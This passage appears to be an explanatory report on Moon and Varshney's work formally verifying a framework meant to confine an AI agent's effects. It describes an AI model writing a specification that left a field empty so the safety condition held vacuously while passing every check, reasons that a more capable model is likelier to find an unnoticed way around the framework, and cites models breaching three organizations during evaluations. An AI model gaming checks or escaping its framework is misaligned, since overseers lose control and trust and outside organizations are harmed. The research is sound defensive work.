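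Moon and Varshney write that the theorem holds relative to the formal state machine, "not relative to the running Python". Dafny translates the verified program into Python, and tests of the translated program recorded only permitted events. However, the state machine leaves out timing, hardware and interactions between programs that run at the same time, so no proof covers these aspects of the running program.

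The experiments also produced a valid proof that gave no protection. The researchers' standard template for safety properties didn't fit one of the test programs. When the AI model writing the specification could see the program's code, it left the relevant field of the template empty. The safety condition applied to every entry in that field, so with no entries it was automatically true. The specification passed all three automatic quality checks and the proof checker. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety condition applies to something.

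The most important premise, which they call *effect exclusivity*, is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified framework. They argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as AI models improve, because the match between the specification and the running software is a property of ordinary code. This is right if the premise is true. But if there is an unnoticed way around the framework, a more capable model is more likely to find it, so the probability of harm does depend on capability. They recommend adding conventional isolation underneath the framework to limit the damage from such gaps.

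The premise that an AI system is isolated can be false. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security evaluations.
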